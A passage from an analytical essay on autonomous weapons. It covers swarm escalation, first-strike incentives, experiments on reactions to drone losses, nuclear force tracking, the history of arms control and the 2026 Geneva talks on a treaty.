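Automation might also give people more time. Horowitz suggests that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, a leader has longer to consider whether the warning is real and may feel less pressure to strike at once.

The benefit of faster detection depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to reach its target and software cuts the time to detect it from four minutes to two. The leader now has 18 minutes instead of 16, which could be enough for another check. But a swarm flying at 50 metres a second can reach another swarm a kilometre away in 20 seconds. Detecting the attack two seconds sooner won't help an officer who needs two minutes to think. Horowitz's argument therefore holds for nuclear warning, provided that people use the extra time to question the software rather than simply trust it, but faster detection does little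 to prevent an accidental fight between swarms.

### Limits in the software

Armed forces could also program limits into the weapons. A commander might order a swarm to stay a certain distance from the border, to hold fire until something has hit it, or to launch no more than ten drones without permission. These limits would work like the circuit breakers in a stock market, except that each side would have to install its own.

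Limiting one side's response can be enough to stop the escalation. In the example, both swarms launched 1.2 drones for every one they thought was attacking. Suppose the swarm that fired by mistake launched only 0.5 drones per attacker from then on, while its rival still launched 1.2. Each swarm's launches would then be 0.6 times (0.5 × 1.2) its previous ones, and the fight would end after five or six drones in total.

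Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts who played a tabletop wargame run by two American research institutions similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned ships, even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. The rules were meant to reduce the risk of collisions and of algorithms causing escalation that nobody wants.

The software can't tell in time whether an attack is real. Holding back prevents a disaster if what looked like a rocket flame was sunlight, but it may lose the battle if it was a rocket. Work's question applies here, because a rival with fewer limits would have the advantage in a real attack. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games crudely illustrate the same problem.

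Cheap drones make restraint easier. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation and could wait before returning fire. An army with thousands of drones can lose 20 while it finds out what is happening. It can also keep its swarms further from the enemy's, so that an attack takes longer to arrive.

It is harder to wait when the target has people inside. Nobody wants a warship's last-line defensive guns to hold fire until the first missile has hit. These guns already fire automatically, but a mistake is unlikely to set off wider fighting because they shoot only at incoming objects. A weapon that protected a crewed ship by attacking whatever seemed to have fired at it would be more dangerous, because when it made a mistake it would hit the other side's ships.

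## Whether autonomous weapons make a crisis more dangerous

A government can keep full control of its drones and still decide to start a war with them. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons would make governments more tempted to plan an attack, including a surprise attack, even if no machine ever fired by mistake. Experiments give some reason to think drones could also make a crisis less dangerous, because officers and civilians react more calmly to losing a machine than to losing a crew.

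### Three incentives to attack first

The first incentive Altmann and Sauer describe is that unmanned weapons keep a country's own soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in a democracy. They quote Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, who said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" abroad. Autonomy would add to this incentive, because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to detect.

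The second incentive is low cost. Small drones can be cheap enough to throw away, and factories may be able to print them in large batches. The third is that a swarm is hard to stop, because it can attack from many directions at once and keep going after losing some drones. A larger aircraft can carry the swarm close to its target, and even a small drone can carry enough explosive to kill a political leader or wreck a radar antenna.

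Altmann and Sauer concede that none of the three is new by itself, and that being cheap does not necessarily make a weapon more likely to be used. But they argue that the three together give a state a strong reason to "seize the advantage of being the first on the offensive".

An invented example separates the effect of smaller losses from the effect of a greater advantage in attacking first. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 if her rival attacks first, 80 if she attacks first, and nothing if the crisis passes. Attacking lowers her expected loss only if she thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80%. If machines replace soldiers and halve both losses, to 50 and 40, the threshold is still 80%. But if swarms make a first strike so effective that she would lose only 50 by attacking first and still lose 100 if attacked, the threshold drops to 50%. Her rival can make the same calculation,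 which gives her another reason to attack quickly.

Swarms that are hard to stop can make a war seem urgent. Cheap machines that reduce casualties can also make it seem worth fighting, because the leader expects to lose less. Suppose she could end the crisis by making a concession that she counts as a loss of 45. She would concede if she counted the war as a loss of 80, but she would fight if she counted it as a loss of 40.

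A crisis is less stable when striking first brings an advantage, and whether drones create that advantage depends on how armies store them. If one drone can destroy a container with 20 enemy drones inside, the side that attacks first gains enormously, as it did when one warhead could destroy a missile carrying several. But small drones are much easier to scatter than missile silos. An army that keeps them in hundreds of barns and vans would lose few of them to a surprise attack and would have less reason to panic.

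Altmann and Sauer concede that escalation requires autonomous weapons on both sides. This is right when the cause is fear that a rival's swarm will attack first. It is less convincing when the cause is that an attacker expects few casualties of its own, because the attacker has even less to fear from an opponent without autonomous weapons.

### Whether cheaper wars would be more frequent

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons would lead to more small clashes between states of similar strength, and that any of these clashes could grow into a larger war. It also argues that a government that started a war of aggression against a much weaker state would face less anger at home, because fewer of its own soldiers would die.

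They assume, generously, that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. They expect the problem to get worse as the weapons improve, because better machines can replace more soldiers. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but there were three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think that weaker states would look for other ways to hurt an attacker. A country that can't kill the invader's soldiers, because there are hardly any on the battlefield, may turn to terrorism or assassination. The attacker's civilians could then be harmed in a war that their government started expecting few losses.

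This is a plausible argument about what leaders would do, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test it. The best evidence comes from research on remotely piloted drones, which also keep soldiers out of danger.

### How people react to losing a drone

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested what happens after one side shoots down the other's aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven games with 28 players who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, and each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response to an attack by a fictional country, Katunia.

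In every game, a Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, a split this complete in the expected direction would happen by chance once in 35 times.

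The discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Among the teams that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, though they knew this could escalate the crisis.

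In a survey, 158 American officers also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot.

In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 1,609 American adults a similar question. The table combines their answers about militarily weak and strong adversaries.

| What the adversary shot down | Wanted a limited airstrike in return | Wanted no response |
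|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 27% | 3% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 21% | 3% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 16% | 4% |
| Drone | 8% | 15% |

These experiments are good evidence about single incidents, but the wargames had no opposing team to respond to the players' moves, and the players were military planners, who don't have to face voters. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting down drones, especially if the owner has only a few. This limit matters for the first-strike argument because a surprise attack might destroy hundreds of drones at once, and a government that could tolerate losing one Predator could not tolerate losing half its air force, even if nobody died.

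### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, an RQ-4 Global Hawk that cost about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, and the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump prepared to strike three targets but called the attack off. He said a general had told him 150 people could die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019). The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

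Trump also pointed out that nobody had been in the drone and said it would have made a big difference if someone had. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results and shows that the drone's price was not decisive.

But the United States came very close to bombing Iran over a machine. Trump said he had stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand. He told NBC that no planes were in the air yet, but a senior official quoted by the United States Institute of Peace said they were. Either way, the decision depended on one person changing his mind late in the evening. The estimate that the strike would kill 150 people also mattered, and a plan expected to kill fewer Iranians might have gone ahead.

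Russia's behaviour in 2015 is a cleaner comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent a warship with air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean, and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The two incidents involved the same countries and were only weeks apart, though Russia may also have been angrier because the jet was its second loss.

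A state can retaliate heavily even when the crew of a downed aircraft survives. In 2018, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 whose pilot survived, and Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response.

### Whether there are more incidents

Because a drone has no crew, losing one is less provocative, but sending one is also an easier decision. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American officers whether they would advise an attack on a chemical weapons plant. He told all of them that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that there was a 50% chance the enemy would attack the American forces. Of those who could use drones, 63% would have advised the attack, compared with 31% of those who could use a crewed bomber and 8% of those who would have had to send ground troops.

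The public's answers were less clear. In a first survey of 303 people, the type of force made no significant difference, though ground troops were slightly more popular than the other options. Lin-Greenberg then asked 1,609 people whether they approved of the government's plan, a more realistic question for people who would never have to order an attack. This time drones were the most popular option, whether or not the mission was likely to succeed.

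People are also more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. In a scenario where an aircraft had flown over military installations and ignored radio calls, 51% of officers would have shot down a drone, but only 10% would have shot down a crewed attack plane. For the public, the figures were 36% and 9%. Many respondents reasoned that destroying a drone would send a message without killing anyone. Officers were more likely to assume that the drone was hostile, although the scenario made both aircraft equally threatening.

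Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He adds that drones can prevent larger clashes by collecting better intelligence, and that a drone attack offends the target's honour less. In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University objects that Lin-Greenberg never weighs the more frequent conflict against the lower risk of escalation to reach a conclusion about the total amount of violence.

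The survey figures allow a rough estimate. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical occasions on which officers could send a drone, and 1,000 on which they could send a crewed bomber. The estimate assumes that every aircraft sent meets officers who respond as the surveyed officers did to an intruder, and that no bomber crew survives being shot down.

| Out of 1,000 occasions | Drone | Crewed bomber |
|---|---|---|
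| Officers send the aircraft | 630 | 308 |
| The other side shoots it down | 323 | 32 |
| Airstrikes in return, if the public's preferences decide | 26 | 8 |
| Airstrikes in return, if governments act like the wargame teams | 0 | 32 |

There are about ten times as many shootdowns with drones as with crewed aircraft, so drones reduce retaliatory strikes only if losing a drone is less than a tenth as likely to provoke one as losing a crew. In the public survey it was about a third as likely, which would mean about three times as many strikes with drones. In the wargames, lost drones provoked no retaliatory strikes.

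This combines answers to three different scenarios, and some of the groups of officers had fewer than 30 people, so it is not a forecast. But it shows that calmer reactions to each incident do not settle whether autonomous weapons make a crisis more dangerous, and that the existing experiments can support either answer.

Incidents in Europe in 2025 fit both of Lin-Greenberg's findings. Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries usually tried to shoot them down, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. The drones led to more intrusions and more shooting, but they did not lead to a wider war.

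These cases provide little evidence about drones that kill many people. Alnajar points out that the book's systematic case studies stop in May 2022, so they leave out Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. The evidence for restraint is also mostly about how a side responds to losing a drone. A government has much more reason to retaliate when a drone has killed its soldiers or civilians.

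Lin-Greenberg lists the effect of greater autonomy as an unanswered question. Losing an autonomous drone should provoke about as little anger as losing a remotely piloted one, since neither carries a crew. But shooting down the autonomous drone may be even more tempting, because there is no pilot to radio and ask what it is doing.

The two kinds of caution also conflict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to send people into battle alongside autonomous weapons, so that a government that starts a war still puts its own soldiers at risk. They argue this would make leaders slower to start a fight, but if Lin-Greenberg is right, it would also make the fight harder to contain once the other side had killed some of those soldiers.

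### Tracking missiles and submarines

A crisis would be most dangerous if autonomous weapons threatened nuclear forces. A country's second-strike capability depends largely on weapons that an enemy can't find, mainly missiles on trucks and submarines. If AI could find them, a nuclear power might feel it had to launch its missiles before it lost them.

Horowitz sets out the case for worrying in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Drones could watch missile trucks for long periods, and software could combine their pictures with other intelligence almost at once. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. AI could also help the navy make better decisions about where to search, and could recognise a submarine more reliably once a sensor had picked it up.

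He then explains why finding the weapons would not be enough. The attacker would have to track every missile truck across a large country at the same time, pass the locations to its own forces, and hit the trucks before they moved. A truck travelling at 40 km an hour covers 10 km during a 15-minute missile flight. The defender would also do its best to hide the trucks.

Suppose a country has 40 missile trucks and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even with a 99% chance for each truck, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy a city.

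Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones are small, have limited power, and cannot easily send messages through water. They would also have to be quiet enough to avoid detection themselves. Horowitz thinks following submarines continuously would take a huge number of sensors, even for British and Chinese submarines, which have to travel through known narrow passages. It would also require better batteries and smaller electronics, so progress in AI alone would not be enough. He accepts that the danger would increase if all these technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

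His argument is strong evidence that a sensible attacker would hesitate, but the defender may still be nervous. In the example, the attacker faces an 87% chance of nuclear retaliation, which leaves a 13% chance that the defender loses its entire truck-based force. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of such an attack would increase distrust, even if no attacker had much confidence in it. They add that a swarm could attack antennas, sensors and command systems as well as the missiles, and that the idea of using stealthy American drones for missile defence reportedly alarmed Russia.

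Fast conventional fighting could also lead a government that fears defeat within hours to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as it receives a warning, or to give local commanders authority to fire them. Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already plan for sudden defeat in a conventional war, so a faster one would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries that use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on one could disable the other.

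### Why confidence in retaliation matters

Horowitz concludes that countries confident they could retaliate are less likely to automate their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. They gain little from extra speed and have a lot to lose from an unreliable system. He thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the centre of nuclear operations. While the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, for example, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said he wanted a crew on board.

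Countries that are less confident in their military forces have more reason to risk automation. Horowitz suggests that Russia may be interested in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers because it believes its conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it might have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described one such system, an unmanned underwater vehicle with a large nuclear warhead. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be more tempted to automate because they consider their nuclear forces vulnerable.

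Automation would not always be a mistake for such a country. An uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for months would be harder to destroy than one that keeps returning to port, so its owner might feel less pressure to fire first. But an accident on board would be more dangerous without a crew to deal with it.

The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz thinks they may like a system that needs fewer people between the leader's order and the launch. But their wish for central control could also make them reluctant to hand any decision to a machine.

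Horowitz presents his conclusion as a prediction, since there is hardly any evidence yet on how countries will use AI in their nuclear forces. His conclusion also makes the tracking question more important. If better tracking makes a country less confident in its nuclear forces, it may automate its response, and its rivals then have to worry about that automation too. The countries with the fewest missiles and submarines would probably feel this pressure first, long before anyone could reliably find an American submarine.

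### Judging a rival's software

Deterrence works only if the other side has a reasonable idea of what it would face in a war. Tirpitz could judge that by counting British battleships, but Horowitz notes that even a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". If a government changed its machines' settings to show resolve, as players did in RAND's wargame, a real opponent might never notice.

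Lin-Greenberg draws on an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that rivals often go to war because they have different information. Suppose countries A and B both claim an island worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from a war. B can expect 40 minus 10, or 30, so it would rather let A have up to 70 than fight. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than a war.

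Now suppose A has secretly improved its drones and puts its chance of winning at 75%, while B still puts A's chance at 50%. A won't accept less than 65, and B won't offer more than 60, so they can't agree. A can't safely reveal the software to prove its strength. If A only announces that its drones are better, B has little reason to believe it, because a weaker country would say the same.

Cheap weapons make this worse. If a war would cost each side 5 instead of 10, a gap between their estimates prevents a deal once it exceeds 10 percentage points, rather than 20. According to Alnajar, Lin-Greenberg concedes in his book that drones reduce the range of settlements that both rivals would accept. Alnajar complains that Lin-Greenberg leaves this out when he later suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports.

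Secrecy also makes it hard to apologise. If a drone attacks the wrong ship because of a software fault, its owner may truthfully call the attack an accident. Horowitz thinks this would be hard to convey, because the other side can't see what went wrong. The other side may conclude that the attack was a test of its resolve.

Autonomous systems can also make a crisis less dangerous. Surveillance drones can reveal that a rival is moving troops, which gives the other side time to prepare and may persuade the rival to stop. Uncertainty about how good the enemy's software is may also deter a cautious government from fighting, though it encourages a government that tends to overestimate its own weapons.

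Uncertainty about a rival's autonomous weapons matters less when a war would be more destructive. If two nuclear powers are sure that both could retaliate, each stands to lose far more in a war than a disputed island is worth, so they can disagree widely about each other's drones and still prefer a deal. They have less room to disagree if either begins to doubt its ability to retaliate. Two neighbours without nuclear weapons never had that much room, and a few months of secret progress in software could be enough to turn a border dispute between them into a war.

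## Whether agreements can limit the competition

Rivals who cannot see each other's software could still agree to limit their autonomous weapons, as the 2015 signatories hoped. Several critics answered that a ban would fail, or that it would leave law-abiding countries exposed. Both sides cited earlier bans, whose mixed record gives each side some support.

### The dispute over bans

Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher, backed the campaign against autonomous weapons before he changed his mind. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015), he called UN bans "virtually useless", citing people who had lost legs to recently laid landmines. He still wanted regulation, and pointed to the automatic guns on warships. Crews use these against fast-approaching objects far out at sea, where the guns are very unlikely to kill a civilian.

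Toby Walsh replied in The Conversation that the UN had very successfully banned biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. He conceded that some states had ignored or never joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but argued that stigma had limited the use of those weapons too. Countries had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty banning them.

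Walsh overstated how well the ban on biological weapons worked. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after scientists began to defect in 1989. The landmine treaty has done better, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia.

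It is still wrong to call the landmine ban "virtually useless", because the 46 million mines destroyed under it can't maim anyone. An imperfect ban can also slow an arms race, but each side must believe that the other is mostly keeping it.

Galliott and Walsh also disagreed about what a ban would cover. Galliott argued that no robot kills without human intervention, since people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh's counterexample was the SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea. He wrote that in automatic mode it can identify and kill a person up to four kilometres away. But he also said that the letter's ban would apply only to offensive weapons, so it might allow the SGR-A1, which looks defensive because it guards a border.

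In *Why we can’t just ban killer robots* (Mind Matters, 2019), the engineer Robert J. Marks argued that terrorists, Iran and North Korea might be able to build autonomous weapons, so the United States needed its own to counter them, though it should avoid using them. If he is right, a country that kept to a ban would be vulnerable to any country or group that didn't.

That follows only if the best way to counter an autonomous weapon is with another one. Ukraine stops most Russian drones with guns, missiles and interceptors, and a ban on offensive autonomous weapons would still allow automatic defences. Marks is more convincing about battles between swarms, which he expects to be too fast for a person to approve every shot.

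### The argument from game theory

Sam Wallace, another critic of the 2015 letter, used game theory to argue that arms control works only when countries keep a stronger weapon as a deterrent. On this view, they can give up poison gas because they still have a worse weapon to punish any country that cheats.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two rival countries each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 2 if both build. A country that builds alone gains 4, and its rival gains nothing. In any single year, each country gains more by building, regardless of what the other does, so both build and get 2 instead of 3. Now suppose a country that holds back can threaten a rival that builds with nuclear weapons, and this threat cuts the gain from building alone to 2.5. Holding back is then the better choice as long as the rival also holds back.

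Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied that they were asking for a treaty, not for one country to disarm alone, and that treaties had curbed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This is a good answer to Wallace because no stronger weapon backed those treaties, although each superpower did keep thousands of warheads as a deterrent. His rule also fits the Second World War badly. Nobody had nuclear weapons for most of the war, but the armies in Europe hardly used gas in battle, partly because each side could retaliate with gas.

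Even if Wallace were right, his argument would not rule out a ban among the great powers, since they would still have nuclear weapons after giving up autonomous ones. His objection is more serious for countries that have no stronger weapon to fall back on.

Quick detection can also make cheating unattractive. Over ten years, a country that keeps the agreement in the example gains 30. If it cheats, and its rival finds out after a year and starts building too, it gains 4 in the first year and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22. If the rival never finds out, it gains 40. Cheating brings a larger gain than keeping the agreement only if it stays hidden for more than five years. Agreements on autonomous weapons therefore depend heavily on whether countries can tell that a rival is breaking them.

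### Why some bans held

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked for patterns in the history of arms control. Some attempts plainly failed. A church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, for example, but armies kept using them.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. A ban is also easier to keep if the rule is clear, if countries can check on each other, and if only a few countries have to agree.

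Blinding lasers are an easy case for a ban. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had both developed such weapons, according to Walsh, but an army gains little by blinding a soldier it could shoot. The ban is also narrow, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, and no army is known to have used these weapons on a battlefield since the protocol took effect.

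Agreements on poison gas have a more mixed record. In 1899 several powers agreed not to fire projectiles whose purpose was to spread it. Germany got round the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders, and both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, which left fewer loopholes. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Since 1997 a further treaty has banned possession too, and its inspectors can visit chemical plants. Syria joined that treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, but investigators found that its forces later used chemical weapons again.

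The rules on submarine warfare collapsed in the Second World War. In the 1930s the naval powers had agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. To obey, a submarine had to surface and warn the ship, losing its main advantage and exposing itself to gunfire. Germany abandoned the rule early in the war. The United States, which had entered the First World War largely because of German submarine attacks, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

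The table compares these cases with a general ban on autonomous weapons.

| Weapon or practice | Military value | Is the line clear? | Can others check? | States that must agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Partly, from injuries | Few at first | Has held |
| Poison gas in war | Moderate, and lower against troops with masks | Yes, after 1925 | Use leaves evidence, and inspectors now check stocks | Many | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
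| Sinking merchant ships without warning | High | Fairly, until the ships carried guns | Yes, survivors can report it | Few | Collapsed in war |
| Autonomous weapons | High where jamming is common | No | Hardly | Many | No ban yet |

The rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning is the most worrying precedent. It failed even though few countries had large submarine fleets and violations were easy to see, because obeying it was too great a disadvantage in war. A rule that a person must approve every attack might fail for the same reason. It would force a drone that lost its radio link to abandon its attack, and armies want autonomy largely so that drones can carry on without the link.

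Autonomous weapons score worse than submarines on the other three factors. They are easy to copy, so many states would have to agree, and people still argue over where autonomy begins. On this record, a general ban would probably not survive a major war, even if states signed one.

### Narrower bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that behave in ways their users cannot predict. It wants restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

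Armed forces would lose little from a ban on unpredictable weapons, since they don't want such weapons. But the ban would be hard to write, because no complex software is perfectly predictable, and a government could always claim that its own was predictable enough.

A ban on targeting people looks clearer, and it would apply where the technology is weakest, since no machine can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. But obeying it would mean giving up a military advantage, because pilots in Ukraine already hunt individual soldiers with drones, and jamming gives their armies a reason to automate this too. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a weapon that targets trucks is targeting people, since a truck usually has a driver.

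Narrow bans could still prevent some of the worst uses described in the 2015 letter, such as machines that search for members of an ethnic group. They would do much less to restrain two great powers building drones to destroy each other's ships.

### How anyone could check

A country that inspected its rival's drones would learn very little about how autonomous they are, since that can depend on a software setting. Inspectors would have to read the code, which no army would willingly hand over because it would show a rival how to defeat the drones. Even if an army did hand over its code, it could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

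Inspectors could more easily check physical features, such as a drone's size, range and explosive charge, or how many drones a factory makes. Such limits would suit Russell's aim of preventing mass production. However, they would also restrict remotely piloted drones, which armies do not intend to give up. Civilian factories also make many of the same parts.

Altmann and Sauer suggest checking how armies use the weapons instead of what the weapons can do. Armies would keep sealed records of who decided to fire, and investigators could open a record if someone alleged that a machine had made the decision.

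An army can seal a record with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The army records what the operator saw and the command to fire, calculates the hash, and sends only the hash to an international body. Outsiders can't reconstruct the video from the hash, so the army's secrets are safe. If investigators later ask for the recording, they calculate its hash and compare it with the one the army sent. Changing even one frame would produce a different hash, so the army couldn't edit the recording without being detected.

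A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was made. An army could fake a recording before hashing it, or leave an attack out of its records and deny that the drone was its own. Governments might also refuse to open any records until the war was over.

A record can also be genuine without proving that a person was in control. An operator who approves 200 attacks in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each. The record would show that a person pressed the button every time, but because of automation bias, the software could in effect have made the decisions.

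The records also don't show what an army could do in the future. A country might have a perfect file for every attack it has made and still be able to switch 10,000 drones to automatic on the first day of a war. Its rivals would worry about that ability, so sealed records could help enforce the laws of war without doing much to slow an arms race.

### The Geneva talks

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The ban on blinding lasers is one of these protocols. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last added a protocol in 2003.

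In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument". By September 2026, more than 70 states considered the results a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The elements would require a responsible human chain of command and limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. People should also be able to stop the weapon where feasible. The experts left out weapons whose users choose the specific target and the time of attack. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles of law and agreed on no bans, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

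The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. The table sets the main proposals beside the outcome.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
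| United States | A first version of a non-binding text | End of 2029 | 30 |
| Outcome | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 20 |

The American government argued that countries could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Russia said existing law already covers the weapons.

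Schialer's plan had a clear majority early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty viewpoint, describes how the text was then weakened. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still told the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

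The final mandate runs for two years. The experts are to work out the instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. It should set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put those laws into practice. The experts must also consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Their first meeting starts on 1 March 2027.

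Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, thought the deal showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The experts will at least write a whole text this time, whereas before they had to list what might go into one. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding recommendation in 2028. By then, armies that change their drones every few weeks will have gone through dozens of versions.

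### What the votes show

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block its resolutions, but they don't oblige anyone to disarm. In 2025 the Assembly called on the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A new draft resolution calling on them to "advance to negotiations" passed the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

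American policy has hardened. When the full Assembly voted on a milder resolution in December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it.

The 163 votes overstate the support for a ban, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. At the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is still a large number, but the majority includes few of the countries that matter most to an arms race.

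### A treaty without the major powers

The News International reports that some observers and former military officers think supporters of a treaty should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters could write a strong treaty quickly this way, because no opponent would have a veto.

Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan would have to obey the rules while Russia, China and North Korea did not. Countries in this position might stay out, or join and later leave, as Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty.

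Walsh would answer that stigma also affects countries that don't join a treaty. Landmines support him to some extent, since the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but stopped producing and exporting them for many years. Cluster munitions are a worse precedent, since Russia, Ukraine and the United States all stayed out of the treaty banning them. Russia and Ukraine have both used them since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine some of its own. Stigma seems to work best while a country has no urgent need for the weapon.

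A treaty among willing states might still slow the spread of autonomous weapons if it stopped their companies from selling the weapons or key components abroad. But it could not end a competition between the United States and China if neither signed it.

### Smaller agreements

Rivals who won't give up a weapon may still agree on ways to avoid an accidental war. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, lower this risk without limiting the weapon by treaty.

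The broadest existing measure is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promise to test their systems properly, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that acts in ways they did not intend. These are sensible precautions, but the declaration is not binding and doesn't provide for inspections. Russia and China have not endorsed it, so the United States learns nothing from the declaration about the software it worries about most.

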